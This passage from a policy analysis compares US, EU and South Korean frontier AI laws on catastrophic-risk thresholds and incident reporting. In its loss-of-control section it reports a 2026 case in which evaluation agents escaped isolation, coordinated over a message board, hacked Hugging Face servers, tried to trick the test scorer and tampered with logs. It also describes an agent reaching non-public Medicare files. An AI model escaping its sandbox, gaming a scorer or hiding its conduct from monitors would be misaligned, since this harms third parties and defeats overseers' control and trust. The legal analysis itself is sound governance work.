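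California's whistleblower rules use a broader definition of catastrophic risk that covers all foundation models. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's models and have legal protection even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The first version of New York's law defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, and it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amendments lowered the casualty threshold and removed the prohibition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

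### Ten attacks that cost $200 million each

Suppose criminals use one model to carry out ten cyberattacks, each destroying $200 million of property. The total damage is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold, but no single attack reaches it.

The result depends on what counts as a "single incident", which the bill doesn't define. If one gang used the same flaw against ten companies on the same night, a court might well treat the attacks as one incident, but it almost certainly wouldn't if ten gangs attacked ten companies over a year. Disputes like this can be expensive. After September 11, 2001, insurers and the World Trade Center's leaseholder spent years in court over whether the destruction of the towers was one occurrence or two.

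The June discussion draft didn't have this problem, because its definition had no single-incident requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The sponsors added the requirement before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July.

The ten attacks could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since the definition covers future harm. If each attack has a 2 percent chance of spreading further than planned and causing more than $1 billion in damage, the chance that at least one of the ten will do so is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. For a hundred attacks, it is about 87 percent. A developer that knew criminals were using its model this way could hardly call a larger attack unforeseeable. The argument fails if all the victims are small, because a hundred thousand attacks on dental practices could cost billions in total with no real chance that any single attack would cost $1 billion.

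### Public facts and faster experts

Suppose a model uses only published facts to write a workable plan for a weapon. The facts are scattered across dozens of papers, some of which contradict each other, and the model works out which papers are reliable and how the facts fit together.

The regulator would probably have the better argument under any of the four texts. The developer would point out that every fact is public, but the exclusion applies only to information that is available "in a substantially similar form", and a plan is not very similar to a collection of papers. Selecting and ordering the facts may be the hardest part of the work. The federal phrase "not publicly available" gives the developer a little more room.

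If somebody posts the model's plan on a public website, the website is a source other than a foundation model. The developer could then argue that the exclusion applies, because the information is public and its model no longer adds to the risk by repeating it.

A model that only speeds up the work raises a different problem. Suppose a trained biologist could build a weapon alone in 24 months, or in 6 with a model doing the reading, planning and troubleshooting. The biologist learns nothing new. The public-information exclusion doesn't clearly apply, because it covers information and the model has mostly supplied labor. The state laws would probably cover this help as "expert-level assistance", while the federal bill would cover it only if a court accepted that fast, tireless labor is not publicly available.

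A faster project is more likely to succeed because the police have less time to discover it, so the model could matter even if the developer argues that it made no material contribution because the biologist would have finished anyway. If the police have a 5 percent chance of discovering the project each month, the chance of finishing undetected is 0.95^24, or about 29 percent, in 24 months without the model and 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, in 6 months with it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could more than double the chance of an attack without supplying any new information.

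### Manipulation and job loss

The definition excludes some harms no matter how many people they affect. If AI put ten million people out of work, for example, nobody would have died in an incident, future wages are probably not property, and replacing workers involves no crime or weapon.

The definition also excludes most mass manipulation. A model that changed the result of an election by persuading millions of voters would not qualify unless the persuasion led to deaths or property loss through one of the listed acts. If 60 users died after a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves in separate conversations, the deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents and so fall outside the definition. But an unsupervised model that tricked people out of more than $1 billion in one coordinated fraud could qualify, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretense.

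Governments have reasons to leave these harms to other laws. Testing a model for weapons knowledge will not reveal much about its effect on unemployment, and a government that could suspend a model for being too persuasive could abuse that power. But a developer could then comply with every duty concerning catastrophic risk without examining how its model might affect an election.

### What a laboratory trial can prove

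All four texts require a material contribution, which is difficult to measure even in a controlled experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work that worries biosecurity experts. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone while attempting a series of tasks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

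In the AI group, 5.2 percent of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet group. The models gave no detectable help on that measure.

However, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

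A developer could cite the completion rates to argue that its model made no material contribution, while a regulator could cite the estimate of 1.4 to argue that it probably did. The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people finished. By a rough calculation, even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

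The trial also used models from mid-2025. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Developers usually release stronger models before researchers can recruit participants, run a trial and publish the results. The trial also tested novices, while the legal definitions cover help to anyone, including people who already have most of the skills.

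If regulators demanded this kind of proof before acting, they would always be a generation behind. The word "risk" in the definition should allow them to act on weaker evidence, such as a model's scores on expert questions, but the bill sets no minimum standard for that evidence.

### Whether the harm threshold is too high

Supporters of a high threshold want developers to know what they must prepare for. When Gov. Kathy Hochul signed New York's original law, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she criticized already included a number of deaths and a sum of money, which are specific measures of harm.

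A high threshold also keeps the law narrow. A threshold of five injuries and $10 million in damage would cover many ordinary ransomware attacks and industrial accidents, leaving safety teams less time to work on pathogen risks. Other laws already deal with smaller harms, since prosecutors can charge hackers and victims can sue.

But a numerical threshold is much easier to apply after an attack than before one. No test can distinguish a model that could help kill 40 people from one that could help kill 60. This hardly matters in biology, because a model that gives serious help with a pathogen could contribute to thousands of deaths, well above a threshold of 20 or 200. The threshold matters more for cyberattacks, where the losses are often spread over many victims.

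Critics' main concern is repeated harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization would weigh all of a model's expected benefits against only its catastrophic risk. If a model helped criminals steal $200 million at a time, the organization would count the money it saved honest users but not the thefts, unless the thefts indicated a risk of larger harm.

A high threshold can also make near misses easier to ignore. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. No one reported a death or a billion-dollar loss, but the Los Angeles Times compared the agent's conduct to "a string of white-collar felonies" and complained that people were treating it as a mistake to learn from.

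Defenders of the threshold can reply that a near miss is still evidence, since after July a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a larger break-in by its own agents. But that reply works only if regulators learn about near misses, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that the state's legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

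Congress could keep the $1 billion threshold and drop the single-incident requirement, as in the June draft, but then the total would grow for as long as people used the model. Almost any product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually contribute to 51 serious injuries. A better rule would add up related incidents over a fixed period, such as attacks within one year that depend on the same capability. The ten $200 million attacks would then count as one $2 billion harm, but 51 unrelated accidents over a decade would not be added together.

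## Loss of control, deception and unauthorized action

Most of the cases so far involved somebody who wanted to do harm, but a model can also do damage nobody asked for. An AI agent that gets stuck on a task may try something its developer has forbidden, such as leaving its sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the developer tests it. Frontier laws and bills deal with this danger mainly by requiring developers to report certain events to the government. They differ most on whether somebody has to get hurt before a developer must report.

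### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- "loss of control" of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

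The bill's loss-of-control item consists only of that phrase, so it doesn't require injury, damage or a showing that a catastrophe was possible. The bill does not define the phrase, although it defines "property" and "model weight".

A lawyer could read "loss of control" in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, a developer loses control only when it can't stop the model. On a middle reading, it loses control when the model gets past a restriction. On the broadest, it loses control whenever the model does something nobody authorized. Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox, looks up an answer on the internet and keeps working until an engineer ends the run an hour later. The middle and broadest readings would count this as a loss of control, but the narrowest would not, because the engineer could have stopped the agent at any time.

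The middle reading is probably the most natural. A driver who skids off an icy road has lost control of the car, even if it stops in a field a few seconds later.

The deception item is much harder to meet, because the model must subvert monitoring in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. Falsely claiming to have finished a task deceives the developer but does not subvert any monitoring. If a model alters its logs so that engineers can't see what it did, it has subverted monitoring, but the developer must report this as deception only if the episode also shows the increase in risk.

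The FRONTIER Act sets a lower bar for reporting an escape than a deception, which is strange because a model that hides its conduct is usually more worrying. The drafting history probably explains this. California's law has the same four items but requires death or bodily injury for the theft of weights and for loss of control. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have removed the injury requirement from both and left the deception item almost unchanged.

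The exclusion for tests makes sense for deception, because developers deliberately give models chances to lie. If they had to report every resulting lie, the most careful testers would file the most reports. But the exclusion applies only to the deception item, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. It probably doesn't apply if a model falsifies its logs during a test of its hacking ability.

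### Deadlines and recipients

Besides the 72-hour report to the government, the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The 72-hour report to the Commerce Department can be short, but it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend it later. The public can file reports through the same confidential channel. The Under Secretary must review every developer's report, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive copies. Everyone else would receive only an anonymized annual summary, the first of which is due by January 1, 2028.

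### Narrower and wider definitions

Under California's SB 53, as codified on the legal website Counsel Stack, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone is injured as a result. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) concludes that deception is the only item on California's list that applies without confirmed harm, and notes that developers often can't see harm because it happens outside their systems. A company may discover that its weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them.

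California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's amended law adopts California's definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours.

Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, has a far wider definition. An "adverse AI incident" can be a loss-of-control scenario, scheming, a risk that a foreign adversary will weaponize a system, a threat to critical infrastructure, or an erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. Attempts also count. The bill lists seven kinds of loss-of-control scenario, any of which is enough. One is a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this includes minor errors, such as a chatbot exceeding the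 word count its user requested.

This wording would be unworkable in a law with a 72-hour deadline, but S. 2938 uses it to guide the Energy Department's tests, and testers have good reason to study even minor failures to follow instructions. The bill would not require the developer to report these incidents.

Moran, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, also has a separate U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would require a report within seven days when a model attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. Moran called it an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The bill's text dates from June, a few weeks before the largest incident of the year.

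His exclusion for tests is also narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. It applies only when a test alone produced the behavior, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate how the model would act in production. If a developer tested a model for deception and found that it would probably deceive real users, the developer would have to report the result.

| Text | Status | What counts without harm | Deadline |
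|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced bill | Unauthorized access to weights; loss of control; deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Only deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours |
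| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced bill | Attempts to evade control, certain dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent |
| S. 2938 | Introduced bill | Almost any disobedience or deception | No duty to report |

### Standards for agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publish technical standards and guidance on how organizations can find every agent on their networks, verify who built it, monitor it and cut off its access. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), NIST would have a year to do this, and the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into how they buy and deploy agents.

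Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on September 9, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). In mid-September, WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced.

Standards like these don't need a legal definition of loss of control, because each organization would set limits for its agents and look for any that exceeded them. The standards would also help possible victims, who get little from the reporting laws. But the sponsors describe standards and purchasing rules, not incident reports, so an organization that found an agent exceeding its limits could choose not to report it. The bill also gives developers that aren't federal contractors no new reason to contain their agents.

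### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It meant most of the agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to exchange messages on a message board and to reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

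The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, but the break-in may still have revealed a catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct fits the FRONTIER Act's definition, so the harder question is whether the potential harm was large enough. Many organizations download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder with the same access and worse aims might have done damage well beyond one company. A regulator could argue that losses above $1 billion were foreseeable. OpenAI could answer that its agents were looking for test answers and that sabotage would not have helped them. The regulator's argument seems stronger as a warning about the next model than as a description of what happened in July.

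California officials did not think the law required a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". But LawAI, a legal research group, writes that the answer under the California, New York and Illinois laws is "far from clear".

The doubt is mainly about the deception item, since nobody reported a death or injury. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, but that argument is harder to make about logs. The test was also designed to elicit hacking, not deception. A regulator would still have to show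 that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in was reportable as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act unless a court adopted the narrow reading that OpenAI kept control because it could end the runs. The deadline is less certain because OpenAI learned in stages what was happening. The table shows when a report would have been due under three deadlines, counting from each of three dates. The 15-day column only illustrates California's deadline, since Snow did not consider the event reportable.

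| What OpenAI knew | 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team saw an agent using a message board and agents on the internet without permission | By early June | By early June | By mid-June |
| June 27: an alert led staff to the message board | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
| July 20: investigators linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face | July 23 | July 27 | August 4 |

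The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. If the reporting period had started on June 27, a report due within 72 hours would have reached Washington eleven days before that date, but one due within 15 days could have arrived the day after it. If the period had started on July 20, the report would have been due two days after OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its involvement.

OpenAI could dispute the earlier dates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. On June 27, on-call staff looked into the alert and decided that the test could continue. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job, which would favor the May date.

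Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. It announced the breach on July 16 and wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, KQED reported. It did not name OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that its own agents were responsible.

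*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* gives three conditions that together justify reporting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable, and nobody can see both the source of the risk and the harm. The third condition fits the events of July well. OpenAI had evidence that agents had escaped, Hugging Face had evidence of an intruder, and a regulator with reports from both might have connected them before July 20. It is much more debatable whether irreversible harm was highly probable.

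*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers its narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

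### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This alone was almost certainly not a catastrophic risk, because opening a file injures nobody and, although data counts as property, the owner of a copied file still has the original.

It is less clear whether the developer would have had to report the event. The FRONTIER Act's item on unauthorized access covers model weights, not other people's files, so the event would have to count as a loss of control. If the developer had confined the agent and it got out, the case would resemble the Hugging Face one. If a user had sent the agent to browse the web, it may have bypassed the portal's restrictions but none set by its developer, and the bill does not specify whose restrictions count.

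California's law would require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer. Moran's bill fits the event best because it lists attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. OpenAI's proposed amendment would also cover the event, but only if the model was in training or under evaluation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have had to report the access to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it was reportable, which could be months after the event. The reporting section does not require anyone to tell the victim or a foreign government, so Australian officials might have had to discover the access themselves or wait for the US government to tell them. Australia had no AI-specific reporting law. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May, only the EU and California required such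 reports, with New York to follow in 2027.

### Too many reports

Critics can object that if every sandbox escape counts as a loss of control, the regulator will receive more reports than it can handle. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this, noting that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. At that rate, a developer doing 500 runs a year would have 950 cases, and five such developers would have 4,750, or about 13 a day. The true rate could be much lower, since the institute may have chosen unusually provocative tests, but developers may also do far more than 500 runs.

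A small office could read 13 short reports a day, but the greater danger is that the important one would look like the other twelve. OpenAI's own staff saw the June 27 alert and decided that it did not justify stopping the test. An official in Washington, with less information, could easily have made the same decision.

But a duty to report would have made someone at OpenAI responsible for gathering the evidence. The team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who dealt with the July incident did not have the same facts, even though they worked for the same company. A report can help even if nobody reads it, as long as writing it makes an engineer ask whether this has happened before.

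The regulator could also sort escapes by severity. An escape justifies a report within 72 hours if the agent reaches somebody else's systems or interferes with the tools that monitor it. Escapes that stay inside the developer's network and do no damage could go into a periodic summary. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months, and Congress could add a count of escapes to those summaries.

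A count would also address a weakness in California's law, SB 53. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that the law has no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. Moran's bill would cover near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. For example, if an agent found a password to a power company's control system and failed to break in only because the password had expired the day before, the developer could not treat that failure as a success for its safeguards.

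### Who decides what counts

The opposite objection is that an undefined term lets developers decide what to report. A developer that reads "loss of control" narrowly will file nothing, and the regulator may never learn that there was a case to dispute. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for "substantial modification" of a model, but not for loss of control.

Developers have other ways to limit what outsiders see. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period included many of the main events but not the warning signs of May and June. OpenAI deserves credit for describing those signs in its own report, but the arrangement did not require it to.

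One defense of the open wording is that a precise definition would soon be out of date. In 2025, few legislators would have thought to list agents that recruit other agents through a message board. Courts routinely interpret undefined terms, and a penalty of up to $1 million a day gives a developer's lawyers a strong reason to report doubtful cases. But the penalty deters developers only if someone can discover that they failed to report. Hugging Face, a technology company, could detect an attack and publish its findings, but a school district might never notice one.

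Congress could keep the general phrase and add examples that always count, such as an agent that enters a third party's system without permission or keeps working after being told to stop. Developers would then have discretion only over unforeseen events.

Even a perfect definition of an incident would not help if developers did not look for incidents. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns the facts, so a developer that keeps poor logs has less to report. Large developers would have to explain in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents, but the smallest covered developers need no framework. The most useful part of OpenAI's request is its proposal that California require monitoring, which would close this gap.

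Someone also has to be able to check the developer's account. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether agents deceived people and whether training had rewarded the misconduct, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power for such an inquiry. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, but a state investigation begins only after the public knows that something went wrong.

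Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department issue subpoenas to check that developers met their reporting duties. In return, the government could not use a developer's reports as evidence against it, except to enforce the reporting rules. This would make companies more willing to admit an escape before they understood it. The bill would also stop officials from using the reports to regulate that developer, except in response to a risk to national security or public safety.

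## Systemic risk in the European Union, and the rules of other countries

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale danger from the most capable models, and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. It can cover a model that swings an election, which the American definitions of catastrophic risk leave out, and ten separate attacks that cost $200 million each, which they would probably leave out. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models.

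### The two definitions

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (springlex, *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*). The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products other companies build on the models.

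Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. This standard compares each model with the best ones of its time. The Act has no list of dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice grow a pathogen.

Because the definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, nobody has to rewrite it when models improve. However, a capability can remain just as dangerous after more advanced models appear. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help a novice make a known pathogen, and the best models of 2028 can design new pathogens. A company that releases a 2026-level model in 2028 could argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, even though it would help the novice as much as before. The Act's compute threshold makes this argument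 harder to win.

### From training run to classification

Under the current text of *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

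Suppose a company plans to train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, at 10^24 a day. The model would pass the EU threshold just after the tenth day of the 90-day run and would never reach the threshold of 10^26 in the American laws.

The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission. It has two weeks from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Providers usually know before the model meets the condition, because developers set aside computing power before they start training, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. If managers approved such a training run on March 1, the notice would be due by March 15, even if training began in April.

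The provider can contest the classification by sending arguments with its notice. These must concern what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations inefficiently and produced a mediocre model would have a decent case. But a company that sends its notice before its model is finished can't yet test it, so its best evidence will arrive months later.

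The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists what it must consider, including the number of weights, the training data, the compute, test results, the model's autonomy and how many people use it. If better algorithms let a company use 10^24 operations to train a model that matches today's frontier models, the Commission could still bring it under the rules. The FRONTIER Act has no such procedure. The Commission can also lower the EU's compute threshold, whereas the American Under Secretary could not lower the American one.

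The Commission can designate a model only if it knows the model exists. A provider that trains a model with less than 10^25 operations must still notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, but the provider makes that judgment first and has an obvious incentive to decide that the model lacks them.

### What the provider must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the articles that set these duties and further ones for models with systemic risk. Providers of those models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models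 and their hardware against theft and tampering.

These duties are broad, and the Act does not specify which tests are enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which compares the Code with Chinese and American rules, lists the four risks that its safety and security chapter singles out:

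- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, where people can't reliably direct a model or shut it down;
- sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behavior.

A provider that signs the Code must write a safety framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework divides each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must describe capabilities that the provider's models do not yet have. The provider must also estimate when it might develop a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached.

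Suppose a provider defines three tiers of hacking capability. A model in the first tier finds known flaws in software, one in the second writes working attacks on new flaws, and one in the third breaks into a well-defended network without help. If the provider's current model is in the second tier, the provider must describe the third in advance and might forecast reaching it in 18 months. The provider would then have 18 months to improve its security, and officials could plan around that date.

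Between full evaluations, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development or a wider release. If the hacking model improved faster than forecast, a test halfway through training could reveal this before anyone outside the company had access.

As under the FRONTIER Act, the company sets its own thresholds. It also writes the forecast, and a company that predicts too late a date gains time. Outside testers could check both, but Schwab and colleagues note that even the EU's detailed rules do not require a third party to do so.

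The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Code had applied to the Hugging Face break-in and the period had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on July 25, two days later than under the FRONTIER Act. The process for near misses is slower. The provider first judges whether the event seriously undermines its case that the model is safe, and if so updates its framework or its report on the model.

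Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing does not guarantee that a company will be found compliant, because the Act presumes compliance only when a provider follows official European technical standards, and Schwab and colleagues found that none existed yet for general-purpose models. According to Schwab and colleagues, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone. The Code's rules on rising capabilities, the most detailed in the world, therefore apply only to the companies that accepted them.

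### One model under both systems

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both thresholds. It has earned $400 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, so it would be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. The table shows how the two texts would treat several possible events.

| Event | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| The company commits to the training run | It must notify the Commission of the model within two weeks | It becomes a frontier developer when training begins |
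| Tests show that the model could help someone make a pathogen | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk, if the help is not publicly available and a large enough attack is foreseeable |
| Tests show that the model could change an election result by misleading voters | Systemic risk from harmful manipulation | Probably no catastrophic risk |
| Ten gangs use it in ten attacks costing $200 million each | The Commission can consider the attacks together | No single incident reaches $1 billion |
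| The company keeps the finished model for itself | Coverage is doubtful | Internal use counts, and the company must report incidents |

The pathogen and election examples both count as systemic risks in the EU because the Act protects society and fundamental rights as well as lives and property. This breadth makes the Act less certain than the American text, which gives developers numbers to work with. Nobody can say how many misled voters make a significant impact on the EU market. Cautious companies may therefore test for too much, and careless ones can argue that their models' effects are not significant.

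The American bill is clearly broader only in the last row. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A provider that plans to sell its model must consider risks during development. One that never plans to sell could argue that it has no general-purpose model under the Act, even though internal use led to the Hugging Face break-in.

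### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had to comply with these duties from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, run its own evaluation of a model and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code by the time these powers took effect, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

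Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, one violation would have to last roughly two years to cost as much.

On July 31, two days before the new powers began, the European Commission opened its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Companies that build products on somebody else's model can use it to allege that the model's provider has broken its duties. These companies may notice a missing document or a bad safeguard before officials do, but they depend on the provider they would be accusing.

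The Commission is still building the expertise to use its powers. It has promised to fund an EU capacity to test models, including their hacking ability, by 2027. Meanwhile, it has hired outside experts, including METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, which has a contract to work on how to assess loss of control.

Schwab and colleagues also discuss the critic Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile because the US government treats control over American AI companies as a matter of national strategy. He thinks countries without leading developers should concentrate on how people use AI. His political point is fair, since the companies most likely to face large fines are American. But rules on use would do little about a model that escapes during testing, before it has any users.

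People also disagree about whether European rules make models safer elsewhere. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documents only to Europeans, since training is the expensive part. The other side argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Each side can be right about some measures. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will also refuse them outside Europe, but a developer can switch off an external filter by region.

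### South Korea's two categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act treats dangerous uses and powerful models separately. Its "high-impact AI" category covers systems in sensitive areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Its "high-performance AI" category covers very large models, and the act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same figure used in the United States.

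A program that decides which hospital patients to treat first is high-impact, even if training it took little computing. Its operator must manage risks, explain results, protect users and keep a person in charge. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is high-performance regardless of how it is used. Its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. If a hospital uses this model to rank patients for treatment, both sets of duties apply.

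Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey that has passed binding duties of its own for developers of general-purpose models. They also found two large gaps in South Korea's act. It names no catastrophic danger, such as weapons or loss of control, and neither the act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice that could add such a channel for high-performance AI was out for public comment in July 2026. A company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), an amount a frontier developer could spend on computing in minutes.

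It is less clear whether South Korean developers must test their models. According to the survey's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a binding duty, but the survey's detailed findings count Article 30 of the South Korean act as one.

### China's binding rules and voluntary frameworks

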